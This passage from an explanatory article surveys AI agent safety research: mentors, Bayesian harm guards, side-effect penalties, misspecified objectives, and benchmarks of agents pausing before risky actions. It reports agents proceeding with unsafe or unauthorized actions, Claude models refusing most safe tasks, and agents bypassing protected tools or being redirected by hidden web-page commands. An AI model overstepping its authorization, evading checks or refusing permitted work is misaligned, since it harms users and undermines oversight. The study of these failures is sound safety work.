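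As the number of rounds T grows, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks a question approaches zero. This is much stronger than a guarantee about the average risk per round. But the speed depends on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent's extra risk over the mentor's shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of rounds with a question shrinks as T^(−1/(4n+2)). After a million rounds, these factors are 0.01 and 0.1 with one feature, but about 0.52 and 0.72 with ten.

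| Features | Factor for extra risk | Factor for questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

With ten features, reducing the risk factor to 0.01 would take 10⁴² rounds. An agent in a hospital or a power grid faces far more than ten features, so the guarantee may be true but of no practical use there.

The 2024 paper covers only the avoidance of catastrophe and leaves open whether an agent could also earn high rewards in an environment that nobody resets and where its actions have permanent effects. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that does this, again with a mentor and the ability to transfer knowledge between similar states. Its average regret and its rate of asking for help both fall towards zero. Plaut and colleagues think this may be the first formal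 proof that such an agent can become self-sufficient in an unknown and dangerous environment.

Asking a mentor for help protects an agent against a factor missing from its model only if the mentor's behaviour already allows for that factor and the agent's description of the situation includes it. At Hanford, an agent that tracked power and control rods but not xenon would have seen little difference between the reactor's first hour and its third. A mentor is most useful for tasks people already do safely, such as driving or surgery. In the worked case, the obvious mentors are the engineers, who overlooked the pathway. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no reliably safe mentor exists for it.

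### Blocking actions that might be harmful

Instead of redesigning the agent, its designers can put a guard between the agent and the world. Yoshua Bengio and co-authors propose a way for such a guard to calculate how dangerous an action could be, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). The guard has a set of theories, each of which gives a chance that the proposed action will cause harm, and updates its belief in each theory as evidence arrives. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every moment and for every action:

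true chance of harm ≤ max over i of [ belief in theory i × chance of harm under i ] / (δ × p)

where p is the guard's initial belief in the true theory. The guard can block any action for which the right-hand side is above a set limit.

The formula works because evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. Belief in the true theory has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its starting value. As long as belief stays above that level, the true theory's term in the formula is at least as large as the true chance of harm. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem relies on the same fact.

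The worked case shows how loose the limit can be. The two theories are the sound and flawed versions of the safety argument, and the larger product is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If δ is 1 percent and p is at least 1 in 1,000, the chance of a runaway is at most 1 in 10. This limit is correct but unhelpful, since even under the pessimistic theory the chance is only 1 in 1,000.

A guard can do better by keeping every theory with a belief above δ × p and using the highest chance of harm among them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* proves that the true theory stays in such a set with probability at least 1 − δ. In the worked case, this lowers the limit to 1 in 1,000, but both limits are far above the break-even probability, so the guard blocks the action either way.

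But the guarantee still has a 1 percent chance of failing, which is too high when a failure could kill everyone. Lowering δ to the break-even probability of one in 1.6 million would make the guard keep every theory it believes with probability above about 6 in 10 billion. The guard would then allow an action only if that action were safe enough under all those theories, and few actions would pass.

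Unlike the pessimistic agent, the guard needs a definition of harm. It also needs a reasonable guess at p and a set of theories that includes the true one, although nobody knows in advance which one that is. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about robots and self-driving cars. If a car's internal model has dropped a parked van that might be hiding a pedestrian, calculating the risk more carefully afterwards won't restore the van to the model. The paper argues for a research direction and reports no experiments, but the same logic applies to any guard.

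Real systems also approximate these calculations, and agents tend to find the places where an approximation is wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on learned simulators, warns that optimization can favour actions whose results a model predicts too optimistically. Suppose 1,000 actions are equally good, and a model's estimates of their value have a standard error of 1 point. The action with the highest estimate will look about 3.2 points better than it is. The exact formula covers every action at once, so while it holds, it protects against any amount of searching. An approximate version loses that protection, and an agent that searches harder is more likely to find an action that the approximation wrongly rates as safe.

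### Penalizing side effects

Designers can also make it costly for an agent to disturb its surroundings. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the agent's reward as

reward for the task − λ × (difference between the actual state and a baseline)

The baseline is usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and λ sets how heavily the agent is penalized for departing from it. Some versions measure how many states the agent can no longer reach, so they penalize irreversible changes more. Others measure how much harder it has become to achieve a range of other goals. Both count lost options against an action, much as the theory of waiting does.

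This approach doesn't require a list of everything that could go wrong. It assumes that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so large changes are usually bad. But it puts no upper limit on the chance of catastrophe, because a large enough reward for the task can outweigh any finite penalty.

The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase breaks in that world, so the agent has a reason to put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. Comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on removes this incentive, but it also removes useful incentives. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping is penalized once for the damage the wind might do inside, and gains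 nothing by closing the door behind it.

Doing nothing isn't always safe. If the agent is driving on a motorway, a baseline of inaction includes a crash. In the worked case, the baseline includes 5,000 deaths, so preventing them counts as a large side effect.

Lindner and colleagues also describe an incentive to do nothing, which arises when small actions have large, unpredictable consequences. For example, just moving around may eventually change the weather. Suppose an agent could do its task in an ordinary way or take a shortcut that bursts a dam.

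| Choice | Reward for the task | Difference from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary method | 10 | 100 |
| Shortcut that bursts a dam | 12 | 120 |

If λ is above 0.1, the penalty exceeds the reward for both the shortcut and the ordinary method, so the agent does nothing. If λ is below 0.1, the agent takes the shortcut. No value of λ makes it choose the ordinary method, because the measure of difference gives almost the same score to a burst dam as to a change in the weather.

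Better prediction makes this problem worse, because an agent that foresees more consequences of an ordinary action incurs a larger penalty for it. Describing the world in less detail helps a little, but chaotic effects can still show up in a coarse description. The main difficulty is that the penalty has to distinguish bad changes from neutral and good ones, which the designers had hoped to avoid.

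### An accurate model with the wrong goal

So far the danger has come from an agent that misjudges what its actions will do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that understands its environment perfectly but maximizes a fixed score that depends only on outcomes and imperfectly captures what its designer wants. They prove that, under certain conditions, almost any such score leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. To make the score safe, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences.

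The paper illustrates the idea with a robot. A robot controlled by a random, untrained network will probably fall over, but a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random score would rearrange the world to suit that score, and the result would almost certainly be terrible for people. In the paper's setting, the danger comes from competence, and limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces good results.

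The theorem holds only under certain conditions, which a particular real environment may not meet. Marklund and colleagues consider cases where nearly all possible outcomes are worth almost nothing to people, and only rare ones are very good or very bad. If they are right, a side-effect penalty offers little long-term protection, because a task reward minus a penalty is still a fixed score for outcomes. The result doesn't apply to an agent that copies a mentor's actions, because such an agent doesn't pursue outcomes. Cohen and Hutter's protection against unprecedented events doesn't require a well-chosen reward either.

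### Do current agents look before they act?

An agent with an accurate simulator could test a dangerous action before taking it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine AI models that process both images and text do this in four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating through a three-dimensional scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and playing Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. The table gives each model's average across the four tasks.

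| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without it | Success with it available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

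Access to a perfect simulator made six of the nine models perform worse. When Qian and colleagues forced the models to simulate before every action, average performance fell in every task. The models often replanned after each simulation without making progress, and those that ran more simulations tended to do worse. They also used the simulator mainly to confirm guesses they had already made. The researchers suggest that an agent should instead propose several possibilities, simulate each and compare the results.

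GPT-5 is a partial exception. Its success rate rose from 77 to 89 percent on the frozen lake and from 6 to 14 percent in Sokoban, two games where a single wrong move can be impossible to undo. This might mean it used the simulator where it mattered most. But the usage rates for these games are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each model played only 64 rounds of each game, so luck could explain the improvement.

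The researchers also tested the models on questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. Five of the nine models used it in fewer than 1 percent of cases, and accuracy hardly changed. The study didn't include Claude or Gemini models, and AI companies have since released much stronger systems, so its success rates are weak evidence of how well the best current agents would do. But it shows that an accurate causal model isn't enough if the agent doesn't know when to consult it or how to use the answer.

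### Do they stop when they should?

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that developers train and test AI agents in ways that reward them for carrying on when they should stop. They call this compliance bias. Many tests check only whether the agent finished the task, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checked. *Designing for Doubt* cites an earlier finding that graders of web agents gave zero both to an agent that declined to act and to one that leaked a user's credit card details.

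One proposal, called informed abstention, has the agent pause before an action, name what is missing and take a specific step to resolve it. If an instruction is incomplete, the agent asks for the missing detail. If it can't tell whether an earlier action worked, it makes one limited check. If an action would have serious consequences, it describes them and asks for explicit approval. If none of these steps resolves the problem, the agent refers it to a person.

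To test the idea, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian wrote 144 simulated scenarios about personnel records and computer infrastructure. In 120 of them the agent lacked something it needed to act safely, and in the other 24 it had everything it needed, including permission. They compared agents with no special policy, agents with written instructions to pause when necessary, and agents whose software ran checks before each action. One of these checks used a separate AI model to judge whether the user had given permission. In the table, the first number in each pair is the share of unsafe scenarios in which the agent stopped, and the second is the share of safe ones in which it completed the task.

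| Model | No policy | Written instructions | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% / 25% | 76% / 4% | 91% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
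| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% / 54% | 78% / 67% | 88% / 83% |

Without a policy, every model went ahead in at least a fifth of the unsafe scenarios, and the Claude models also refused most of the safe ones. With written instructions, GPT-4o stopped more often when it should have, but it completed only one of the 24 safe tasks. The automatic checks gave the safest results for every model and made most models more useful too.

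These results are preliminary. There were only 24 safe scenarios, so each one changes a score by about 4 points. The authors also wrote the scenarios around the same kinds of gap their checks look for. They think that in some of the remaining failures the agent refused on its own without triggering a check, so the true safety rates may be a little higher.

Still, stopping 90 percent of unsafe actions isn't nearly enough if the remaining 10 percent are irreversible. An agent that is tempted to act unsafely ten times has about a 65 percent chance of doing so at least once, assuming the situations are independent. The problem also occurs outside simulations. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had taken actions nobody had authorized.

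### Which guarantees apply to real agents

None of the theorems about pessimism, asking for help or limits on harm covers the language-model agents that companies now deploy. These agents don't keep an explicit list of world-models with a probability for each, so nobody can set β for them or check that the true theory is on the list. They can ask people for help, but nobody has shown that the way they judge which situations are similar satisfies local generalization. A developer who adds confirmation requests to an agent is therefore using an idea from this research without its proven guarantees.

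Automatic checks do provide a more modest guarantee. Because they run in the software around the AI model, they happen before every action that goes through a protected tool, regardless of the model's own assessment. A written instruction is weaker because other text can override it, such as a malicious command hidden on a web page that the agent reads. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also designed their checks to report which condition the agent failed to meet each time they block an action, so the user knows what to fix.

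But this only guarantees that a check will run, and the check can still reach the wrong answer. The separate model may misjudge whether the user gave permission. The agent may find a way to act without using a protected tool. And somebody has to decide beforehand which actions need approval, using their own causal model of what could go wrong. If they don't realize that restarting one server will erase another's data, they won't mark the restart as dangerous.

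Ma and colleagues recommend that an agent considering an irreversible action, but unsure about something important, should gather more information, wait if it can, or switch to a backup plan. For most software agents, waiting does little harm. If asking for approval takes two minutes and an accidental deletion would take 1,000 hours to repair, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 30,000, provided the person asked would notice the mistake. But someone who has approved thousands of harmless requests in a row probably won't notice the bad one. Developers therefore need to keep the list of actions that require approval short and withhold the most dangerous tools from agents that don't need them.
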